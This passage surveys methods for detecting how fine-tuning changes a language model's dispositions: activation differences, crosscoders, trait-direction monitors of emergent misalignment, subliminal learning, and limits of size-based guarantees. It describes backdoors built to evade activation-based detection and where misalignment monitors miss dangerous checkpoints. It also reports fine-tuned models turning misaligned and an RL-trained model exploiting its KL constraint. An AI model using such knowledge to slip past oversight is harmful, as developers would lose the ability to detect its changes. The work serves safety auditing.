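Access to the readings clearly helped the agent more than ten times as many queries did. But a grade of 2 is easy to earn. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could earn it by identifying medicine as the subject, without noticing that the advice was bad. ADL is much better at finding the subject of the training than which dispositions changed.

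Blasi Núñez and colleagues reran the test on three misaligned Qwen models. ADL averaged 3.55, their own method 2.67, and an agent that could only question the models 1.80. Their method's descriptions tended to open with a label such as "blog-style article", and the agent reading them mistook these labels for the main finding.

Like Diff Mining, ADL can detect a backdoor only through the backdoor's effect on how the model processes ordinary text. It also did badly on the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues designed to keep that effect small.

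### The overfitting objection

Minder and colleagues suspect that ADL works so well because narrow training overfits the model. To test this, they took the average difference, scaled it to a vector d of length 1, and undid the change along it:

h_new = h_tuned − d dᵀ(h_tuned − h_start)

Here h_tuned and h_start are the two models' activations at the same token. Undoing the shift raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On general web text it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The Gemma result was unclear, because undoing changes along unrelated directions also disrupted that model.

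They then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents about each false fact. One web passage for every ten documents already weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also believed the false facts less firmly, but belief weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama. So the trace can fade while a model keeps much of the implanted belief.

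Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to detect from activations. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their chat versions and found little or no readable trace. Three models adapted to medical, food and satellite images had clearer traces than the chat models, but less clear than narrowly fine-tuned ones. An agent given only the ADL readings did better than one given only 50 queries, but an agent given the readings and five queries did no better than the agents without readings.

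An empty ADL reading is therefore almost no evidence about a model trained on varied data. ADL is more useful for detecting a narrow final stage of training. For models fine-tuned on false facts, the agent did about as well when ADL compared them with the base model, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

The objection also applies to other methods tested on narrow model organisms. Their success rates in these tests probably overstate how well they would work on an ordinary fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training these organisms without losing the intended behavior.

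### Splitting activations into features

Averaging also hides changes that occur on only a few texts. If we treat the log-odds in the two-weight model as its activation, the average difference over all prompts is −9.99 for update B but only 0.01 for update A.

Sparse autoencoders can keep such changes separate. A layer's activation may contain 4,000 numbers, yet it can represent far more than 4,000 concepts, because only a few of them matter at any one token. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, often tens of thousands, and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

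h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and f is its strength at that token, which is zero for nearly every feature. The term b is the same for all tokens. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible while keeping most features at zero. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

The simplest comparison passes both models' activations through one autoencoder and looks for features whose average strength changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) did this for a model whose medical training data included advice to delay care for urgent symptoms. Features for acute injuries and chest pain became weaker, while one for diet and long-term risk became stronger. But a feature for poisoning and overdose emergencies also became stronger, so the list of changed features alone would not have made the change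 in the model obvious.

### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained only on the starting model may have no feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models but gives each feature two directions:

h_start ≈ b_start + f₁d₁,start + f₂d₂,start + …

h_tuned ≈ b_tuned + f₁d₁,tuned + f₂d₂,tuned + …

The strengths f are the same in both lines. If only the tuned model uses a feature, its direction for the starting model should shrink to nothing. The usual score is the relative norm

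r = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_start‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

which is 0.5 for a feature equally important in both models, 1 for one found only in the tuned model, and 0 for one found only in the starting model.

For update A, the sparsest crosscoder has a constant of −5 for both models and one feature, which is active on rare prompts and has length 0 in the starting model and 10 in the tuned model. For update B, the constant is −5 for the starting model and −15 for the tuned model, and the only feature is also active on rare prompts, with the same lengths. The backdoor and the safety training therefore have identical feature lists and differ only in the constants, which capture the kind of uniform shift that ADL measures.

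### Features that only seem to be new

A feature can have r = 1 even though the starting model has the concept too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this to the original training loss, which adds a penalty proportional to

f × (‖d_start‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

for every feature. The penalty can erase a weak direction completely. Suppose a concept has strength s in one of the models, and hold f at 1. The crosscoder then chooses the length d that minimizes (s − d)² + λd, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The solution is s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the starting model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its r is 1, when it should be 0.83.

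The penalty also doesn't favor one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature adds f‖d_start‖ + f‖d_tuned‖ to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add the same total. The crosscoder can therefore represent one concept as two features, each seemingly unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly unique features that pointed in the same direction.

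Their check, latent scaling, measures how well a supposedly new feature explains the starting model's activations. It finds the multiple β of f × d_tuned that best fits each model's activations and divides the starting model's β by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In their comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, most of them wrongly.

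A variant called BatchTopK removes the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. It produced far fewer false positives. The features it found in the chat model included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

### Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK can still miss a narrow change. Suppose a feature of length 10 exists only in the tuned model and is active on one prompt in 1,000. Learning it lowers the average squared error by 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. Learning a shared feature of the same length that is active on one prompt in ten lowers the error by 10 in each model. Because the number of active features is limited, training favors the shared one.

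Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, correct for this by reserving 20% of the dictionary for shared features and making the rest predict the difference between the models. The extra loss is

‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σ f × (d_tuned − d_start)‖²

where the sum covers only the non-shared features. Part of the training text consists of general prompts with answers written by one model or the other, since the effects of fine-tuning should be stronger there than in random web text.

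The paper tested Delta-Crosscoder and other methods on ten narrow model organisms. A method succeeded if it found a feature that changed the relevant behavior when used for steering, and if the examples that activated the feature most strongly fit that behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, an earlier version with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

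One to three features were usually enough. Steering an ordinary model along one of them made it endorse the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled misalignment and another controlled refusal. Adding the misalignment feature to the starting model made it misaligned. Subtracting it from the tuned model reduced misalignment, but the effect was weaker. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals.

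To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless data, to see whether the method can distinguish a harmful change from an ordinary one.

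When a grader model read the results without querying the tuned model, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on emergent misalignment and false facts, but worse on subliminal learning. It requires training on about 200 million tokens, while ADL requires none. Its main advantage is that it produces separate features that can be tested one at a time.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models that have different layer sizes and vocabularies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A can't help reconstruct B, so its direction in B is exactly zero.

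Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Another comparison revealed a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected.

In simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, the divided dictionary found more of the concepts unique to one model, but it usually gave more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false positive. But for measuring a fine-tuning run, a model from another family is a poor substitute for the starting model, because the differences also include everything the two developers did differently before the fine-tuning.

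### Predicting side effects

MNEME (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving Your MNEME*) uses a crosscoder to predict which other abilities or behaviors a run has changed. The method trains the crosscoder on general text and identifies the features that became stronger or weaker. A language model then describes each of these features and assigns it to a category such as "religion".

In the first test, three models were trained to remove their knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, a process called unlearning. MNEME predicted which subjects in a general knowledge test the models would do worse on with 92–98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guesses. For a Qwen model trained on insecure code, MNEME's accuracy on a similar test was 92.2%, but it found only 63% of the subjects on which the model had got worse.

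The results for harmful behavior are weaker evidence. In the insecure-code model, amplified features matched 68.2% of the harmful cases (the recall). Accuracy was also 68.2%, and precision was 100%. This combination is possible only if the test contained no harmless cases, so it could not measure false alarms.

The same pattern appears in the tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After training on ordinary instructions, MNEME scored 92.9%, but GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing the side effects without any activations. After training on ten examples that taught absolute obedience, MNEME scored 82.2%, compared with 37.1% for guessing. Kassem and colleagues describe their findings as correlational because they did not establish that the changed features caused the side effects.

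### Features as a measure of size

The number of changed features is a poor measure of how much a model changed, because it depends heavily on the dictionary. The original crosscoder found many more chat-only features than BatchTopK did in the same pair of Gemma models, and Jiralerspong and Bricken themselves set the share of features that would be exclusive to one model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences between models come from training the dictionary. The number also doesn't reflect how serious a change is. Delta-Crosscoder found one main feature for false beliefs about baking and two for broad misalignment.

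*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) counted the features that fine-tuning switched on or off in an autoencoder trained beforehand. Using the same autoencoder for every run makes these counts more comparable. However, features for code changed even when the training had nothing to do with programming, so a count would still need a control run.

Strength is more promising. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) ranked features by how much mathematics training had changed them in a Qwen model. Removing the most changed features lowered the model's mathematics scores quickly, while removing random ones left them high. In the MNEME experiments, the crosscoder's directions got shorter as unlearning removed more knowledge. This suggests that strength can track the size of a change within a series of similar runs, though Kassem and colleagues give no correlation.

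Another method measures the total change in activations without a dictionary. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first scale all activations to the same length. They then take the mean squared distance between the two models' activations on the same text and divide it by the usual spread of the starting model's activations across neutral prompts. They call the result the activation shift, and a shift of 1 is about as large as the usual difference between neutral prompts. In the Llama models trained to hide a word, the median shift was 0.72 on prompts about the game and 0.18 on neutral ones. Across the four starting models, the median shift was roughly three to five times larger on game prompts than on neutral ones.

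They did not test whether a larger shift comes with a larger change in behavior. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, unscaled activation change was a much worse predictor of forgetting than KL divergence. To test this directly for dispositions, one could train models toward the same trait by different amounts and compare the total change in features or activations with a measured disposition profile.

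The choice of text would still matter. In the two-weight model, the mean squared change in log-odds over all prompts is 0.1 for update A and 99.9 for update B. On rare prompts alone, it is 100 for A and 0 for B.

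## Movement along trait directions, compared with other measures

Investigators can also measure how far the activations shift along the direction of a trait chosen in advance. Like a projection onto a danger direction in weight space, the result has a sign, so it shows whether training moved the activations toward the trait or away from it.

### From contrasting prompts to a direction

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of this measure with others. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (acceptance of human correction). For each, they wrote five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. For example, one harmlessness prompt tells the model to refuse requests that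 could cause harm, and an opposing prompt tells it to help regardless of harm.

They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the starting model's activation at the last token before its answer. This gave 150 activations with the trait and 150 with its opposite. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

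Each question appears on both sides of the subtraction, so much of what is specific to that question cancels out. The researchers chose a layer by testing where adding the directions to the activations changed the model's answers most without making them incoherent.

They then ran the starting model and the tuned model on 115 neutral prompts and averaged each model's activations:

shift along d = (h̄_tuned − h̄_start) · d

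Suppose activations contain only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) with its opposite. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the trait direction d is (0.6, 0.8). A run that moves the average activation by (1, 2) shifts it 2.2 along d. A run that moves it by (2, −1) shifts it only 0.4 along d, though both movements have length 2.24.

In the two-weight model, the direction for harm is upward in log-odds, so the average shifts of −9.99 for update B and 0.01 for update A both have the right sign. But a random sample of 115 prompts has an 89% chance of including no rare ones, in which case the measured shift for A would be zero.

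### A comparison on the same runs

Nghiem and colleagues used the seven shifts to detect emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA adapters. They used four datasets for calibration: insecure code, bad medical advice, grade-school mathematics, and mostly harmless conversations in which the assistant sometimes complied with a harmful request. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts.

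The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly false professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. It used three random seeds and 13 checkpoints per run, for a total of 468 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the tuned model answered 72 open-ended questions once, and GPT-4o judged the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this threshold. The monitor raised an alarm when its predicted rate of misaligned answers was above 6%.

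The researchers fitted predictors to several other measures in the same way. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Basis for the prediction | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
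| Shift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the adapter's update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the adapter's whole update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The seven-trait profile did best. At the same false-alarm rate, it missed 4 dangerous checkpoints, while the size of the activation shift missed 52. All five of the profile's false alarms came in runs that later crossed the 6% threshold. The location of the weight change also mattered, since layer-by-layer sizes missed far fewer dangerous checkpoints than the total size of the weight change did.

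The choice of traits contributed to this result. When the researchers replaced them with seven qualities unrelated to safety, such as humor and formality, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%.

The advantage also depended on the prediction method. Each row in the table uses whichever of three methods missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints. With ridge regression, a linear method, the seven shifts missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and gave 21.1% false alarms, no better than the layer-by-layer update sizes. The test may also have been fairly easy. Near the 6% threshold, a rate estimated from 72 answers has a standard error of 2.8 points, so borderline labels would be close to random. A monitor would be very unlikely to match 98% of the labels unless most checkpoints were well above or below the threshold.

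The seven trait directions overlap, so the shifts along them aren't separate measurements. Honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, while harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues also tested all seven traits with 140 new prompts and combined the results into one safety score. The monitor's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the drop in that score. This supports the profile as a measure of overall misalignment, but it doesn't show that a shift along the sycophancy direction measures sycophancy. The absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.95 that Elcock and colleagues found are better evidence for individual traits, though they measured the distance between a trait's two averages, not movement along a fixed direction.

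### Why size alone fails

One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven shifts in the calibration runs. Models that moved along it mainly became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. A monitor that used only the distance along this axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, because runs that move the same distance can differ in misalignment. For example, two Llama runs moved the same distance but had different full profiles. The one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, and the one trained on subtly false advice had a rate of 29.2%.

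To separate the effects of harmful content from those of training in general, the researchers started with a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behavior in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, then trained separate copies of each model on the two versions. The reckless stories produced misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while the safe ones never produced more than 0.5%. But the safe stories still moved Llama's seven-trait profile 72% as far as the reckless ones did, Qwen's 65% as far, and Mistral's and Gemma's about a third as far.

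The full profile mostly distinguished the two versions. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. In Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints, it missed four.

The distance a model moves is even less reliable as a warning sign in long training runs. In runs of 626 steps on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although the models stayed safe throughout. Adding the number of training steps and the average distance moved per step to the alarm's inputs nearly eliminated these false positives. The alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

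### Where the monitor fails

All 217 dangerous checkpoints in the main test came from training on harmful advice, and one of the calibration datasets also consisted of harmful advice. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of the calibration and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and 100% in Qwen and Gemma.

A lack of dangerous examples explains much of this. When the calibration data excluded all harmful advice but included the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in advice runs, compared with 68.0% when the sports data was also excluded. Without the sports data, the calibration data contained no dangerous checkpoints for Qwen or Gemma. A random forest averages the rates it was fitted on, so it could not predict a rate above 6% for those two models. A developer therefore has to make a model misaligned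 on purpose, several times, before this monitor can detect dangerous checkpoints.

Changes in how the developer trains the model also reduce the monitor's accuracy:

- **Full fine-tuning.** A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It still ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but its predicted rates were too low. The shift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps with LoRA and leveled off within 10 under full fine-tuning.
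- **A different model.** A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, but none in Qwen 2.5 14B. Calibrating on the larger Qwen model itself cut the misses to 16.4%.
- **A misaligned starting model.** The monitor never raised an alarm. This is understandable, because a shift measures change from the starting model and not how misaligned that model already was. Recalibration didn't solve the problem. At thresholds up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or dangerous.
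- **Different wording.** When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the system prompts used to find the directions, misses rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, though the AUROC hardly changed.

The monitor usually doesn't give advance warning. In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it first raised an alarm at the checkpoint where the model crossed the threshold. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in four. The monitor is cheaper to run than a behavioral test because it needs only the activations on 115 prompts, not generated answers and a judge to score them. A developer could run it on every checkpoint and run the full test only after an alarm.

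### Number sequences that install a direction

Subliminal learning provides causal evidence that a trait direction can be what training changes. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to love cats and a student trained on the teacher's number sequences. They calculated two vectors from the same number prompts x:

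teacher vector = average of h_start("You love cats" + x) − h_start(neutral prompt + x)

student vector = average of h_tuned(neutral prompt + x) − h_start(neutral prompt + x)

The teacher vector is a trait direction, and the student vector is the shift that training caused. As training continued, the student vector aligned more closely with the teacher vector. In students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

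They then added the student vector to the starting model's activations, which made it favor cats without any training. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to the starting model's values removed more than half of the student's preference for cats. When they deleted the teacher vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference.

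Their explanation is that adding the cat vector also changes which numbers the teacher generates. Those changes mean nothing to a reader and depend on the details of that model. A student with the same starting weights can predict the numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals. Across 16 animals, the preference was more likely to transfer if adding the teacher vector directly also produced it (rank correlation 0.75). The preference did not transfer for the four animals where adding the vector had no effect.

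Measuring the shift along a cat direction could therefore reveal a change that isn't apparent in the training data. But a student's activations can also shift along a vector without any change in the dispositions that testers care about. When Blank and colleagues added random vectors to the teacher, students learned those too, without acquiring any recognizable trait.

The account has limits. Resetting the vector did not remove the whole preference. Neither full fine-tuning nor plain gradient descent, which adjusts every weight with the same learning rate, transferred any preference. Nief and colleagues found the same for full fine-tuning. The main experiments also concerned simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complex behavior. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained a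 student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. Averaging the shift over prompts without names could easily miss such a change.

The same team also transferred skills that no single vector fully reproduced. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best vector they could find raised it only to 48.8%. In another task, a student learned part of an arbitrary numerical function. A vector matched the student on ordinary inputs, but on inputs outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variation in the outputs, compared with the student's 29%.

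### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A trait direction comes from the starting model, and training may change how the model represents the trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, that makes this problem explicit. Let s be an answer's trait score, such as its activation's position along a trait direction. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

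change in the average score = covariance of ω and s + average of ω × (change in s)

The first term is the change from the model giving some answers more often and others less often. The second is the change from the same answers getting different scores. Suppose half of a model's answers score 1 and half score 0, and training raises the share that score 1 to 60%. The first term is 0.1. If every answer's score also rises by 0.05, the second term is 0.05 and the total change is 0.15.

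Nghiem and colleagues measured activations on fixed prompts, before the model had written anything, so their shifts consist entirely of the second term. Such a shift could mean that the model has moved toward the trait, or that it now represents the trait in another direction. Soubki and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by measuring activations at one layer and training only later layers, so a given answer's score couldn't change, but an auditor can't do that once a run has finished.

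Training can in fact move these directions. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples. They had first extracted a small set of refusal directions from the starting model, and they extracted a new set at later checkpoints. To measure how far the directions had moved, they used a score that, for a single direction, equals

1 − |cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one|

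This score rose during training, while harmful prompts produced steadily less activation along the original directions and the model complied with more harmful requests. The drop in activation therefore correctly indicated that refusal had weakened, but its size may also reflect a shift of refusal to other directions.

Other evidence suggests that trait directions can last. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Adding them to the activations of the finished chat model still increased the corresponding traits, after far more training than a typical fine-tuning run involves. This shows only that adding an old direction still has an effect, and the tuned model may produce the trait in some other way when nothing is added. For example, Glass and colleagues' models started refusing again even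 though the weight component that researchers had deleted remained almost absent.

An investigator can check the trait direction by extracting it again from the tuned model, which takes little compute. If the old and new directions are nearly parallel, a shift along the old one is easier to interpret. If they differ substantially, the investigator should give more weight to behavioral tests.

### The shift common to all fine-tuning

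If opposite traits were two ends of one scale, training toward opposite behaviors would move activations in opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of their study by fine-tuning 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait, and measuring how far training had moved the average activation on 50 neutral prompts.

All 276 pairs of shifts had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.09 and 0.84. Even traits that behaved like opposites in tests, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, moved the activations in partly the same direction. A common direction accounted for 52% of the length of each shift. If two shifts shared only this component, their cosine similarity would be 0.52², or about 0.27.

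Even with the common direction removed, the shifts for traits with opposite behavior were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Hunter and colleagues had also found six groups of related traits in this version's behavioral tests, but only the empathy group appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

The Qwen result may exaggerate the common part, because the researchers started from a base model. Teaching it to answer questions in a consistent format probably causes a large shift whatever trait the answers show. But Nghiem and colleagues found something similar in Llama and Gemma models that were already assistants. Training on harmless mathematics moved the seven-trait profile in almost the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice, and the two differed mainly in how far they moved it.

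A raw shift along a "harmful" direction is therefore weak evidence that the training content was harmful. Subtracting the shift measured in a control run on ordinary answers should remove much of the common part, but Hunter and colleagues' result suggests the sign of what remains may still not match the change in behavior. However, they compared different traits rather than the two poles of a single trait. A more direct test would train the same assistant toward honesty in one run and dishonesty in another, then check whether the two shifts along the honesty direction have opposite signs.

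## Whether a small update guarantees unchanged dispositions

A developer might hope to skip behavioral testing whenever an update is small enough. That would require a threshold, in nats, bits or distance between weights, below which no disposition changes. The argument against any such threshold has three premises:

1. Whatever reference prompts a tester chooses, some dispositions concern situations that are rare among them.
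2. The usual measures of size add up changes over weights or average them over prompts.
3. Such a total can be small even if the model's behavior in one class of situations changes completely.

A small measured size for an update therefore does not guarantee unchanged dispositions. This argument applies to the measures in common use, which average over inputs. But a measure does not have to average, and ordinary training may seldom change behavior on only one rare class of inputs.

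### Why some situations are always rare

At most 1,000 non-overlapping classes of prompts can each make up 0.1% or more of a reference set, and there are far more possible conditions than that. For example, an eight-digit trigger could be any of 100 million numbers.

A tester who suspects a particular condition can add prompts for it, but the condition may be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The system prompt during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then asked each model for its name in the answer format used for the 90 examples. Without a system prompt, most of the tuned models rarely or never answered "Hitler". A system prompt telling them *never* to adopt unexpected characters often made them give that answer.

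Researchers disagree on whether mixing harmless data into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the tests. In two Qwen models, longer test questions substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment.

### How small the total can be

Suppose one class makes up a share q of the reference prompts, the KL divergence on that class is K, and nothing else changes. The average KL is then q × K. For update A, the class is the rare prompts and K is 4.93 nats, so the update would pass a threshold of 0.01 nats if fewer than one reference prompt in 493 were rare. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 nats would only change this to one in 4,930. A threshold of zero would exclude every such update, but also nearly all useful fine-tuning. Strict limits interfere with useful training well before that point.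 *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that differed from what they already did.

Distance between weights has the same problem. Suppose the two-weight model's internal signal for a rare prompt has strength 100 instead of 1, so the log-odds of harm are −5 + 100 × w₂. Changing w₂ by 0.1 then has the same effect as changing it by 10 did before.

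Real models can also change in only one area. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for 10 steps in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Its safety score collapsed, while its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed intact.

### Bounds for the worst case

An auditor could report the largest KL on any prompt instead of the average. Pinsker's inequality would then limit how far the rate of any behavior could change on any prompt. Update A would fail such a test. Finding the largest value is difficult because it requires either trying every prompt or proving a bound that covers them all.

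Even a proven KL bound limits behavior only relative to the starting model's probabilities. For example, making a model always give an answer it used to give 5% of the time requires only ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats of reverse KL. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this matters when the starting model imitates trusted people. In a situation unlike any in its training data, an ideal imitator can't rule out simple behaviors, including ones those people would never choose. RL can then make such a behavior dominant with a small total KL, however long the model acts. When they trained a model with a KL penalty tying it to Mixtral-8x7B, it exploited this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They still prefer KL to total variation, which they show would be a much worse constraint.

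Another approach is to follow a weight change through the layers, which gives a bound for every input without running the model. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, do this for a simple network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix Wᵢ, and all but the last then set negative numbers to zero. Suppose an update adds Uᵢ to that matrix. If Dᵢ is the distance between the old and new activations after layer i, and hᵢ is the old activation, then

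Dᵢ ≤ (‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖) × Dᵢ₋₁ + ‖Uᵢ‖ × ‖hᵢ₋₁‖

where the norms of matrices are spectral norms. The first term is the difference from earlier layers, amplified by this one, and the second is the difference that this layer adds. Setting negative numbers to zero can't push two vectors further apart, so it adds nothing. Applying the inequality to all d layers gives

change in output ≤ e × B × (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)

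where e ≈ 2.718 and B is the greatest length of an input. The formula holds if no layer changes by more than 1/d of its norm.

The product of the norms makes this bound loose. If each of 32 layers can amplify its input by a factor of 1.2, the product is 1.2³², or about 340. Suppose an update changes every layer by 0.1% of its norm, and inputs have length 1. The bound allows the output to change by about 30, more than the change of 10 in log-odds that update A needed. To guarantee a change below 0.1, the update would have to stay under 0.0004% of each layer's norm. By comparison, rounding to bfloat16 can change a single weight by up to about 0.4%.

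The bound on how much a real transformer amplifies a change can be very large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited how strongly a transformer could amplify a change in its input. Such a limit is also relevant to weight changes, because changing one layer alters the input to all later layers. They had to modify the architecture because standard attention has no finite limit on amplification over all inputs. With amplification held below 10, a model with 145 million weights reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they matched the ordinary model's accuracy, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

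In practice, the amplification was far smaller than that. On 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the enormous bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound assumes that every layer receives its input in exactly the direction it amplifies most.

Chen and colleagues avoid the product over layers by adding random noise to the weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an update moves the weights by a distance ‖Δ‖, the noisy model's average benchmark score can fall by at most

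‖Δ‖ / (σ√(2π))

They found that noise with σ = 0.003 left Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score at 0.9 or higher. For a starting score of 0.9, the guarantee ends when ‖Δ‖ reaches 0.0068. Wang and colleagues' run on harmless instructions moved Qwen3-8B about 6 along a danger direction, nearly 900 times as far, before most of the safety loss occurred. The guarantee also covers only the average score, so it would not exclude a complete change on rare prompts.

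### How often ordinary fine-tuning isolates a rare class

One class can change alone, but this may not happen often. The best evidence that ordinary training shifts activations in a similar direction across inputs comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They trained LoRA adapters for 18 models on 17 tasks and compared each input's change in activations with the average change for that task. The cosine similarity averaged 0.91, which fits the common direction that Hunter and colleagues found across traits.

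They then replaced what the adapter added at each matrix with its average, so that every input received the same vector. The models kept 85% of their improvement, but 74% when the task was an arbitrary rule, such as a lookup table, that they could learn only from the training data.

This is weaker evidence against conditional dispositions than it seems. The test inputs came from the same task as the training data, so the experiment does not show what happens on unrelated prompts. Later layers can also respond to the same vector differently depending on the prompt. When Gröger and colleagues removed the shared vector instead, the models kept 61% of their improvement on the tasks.

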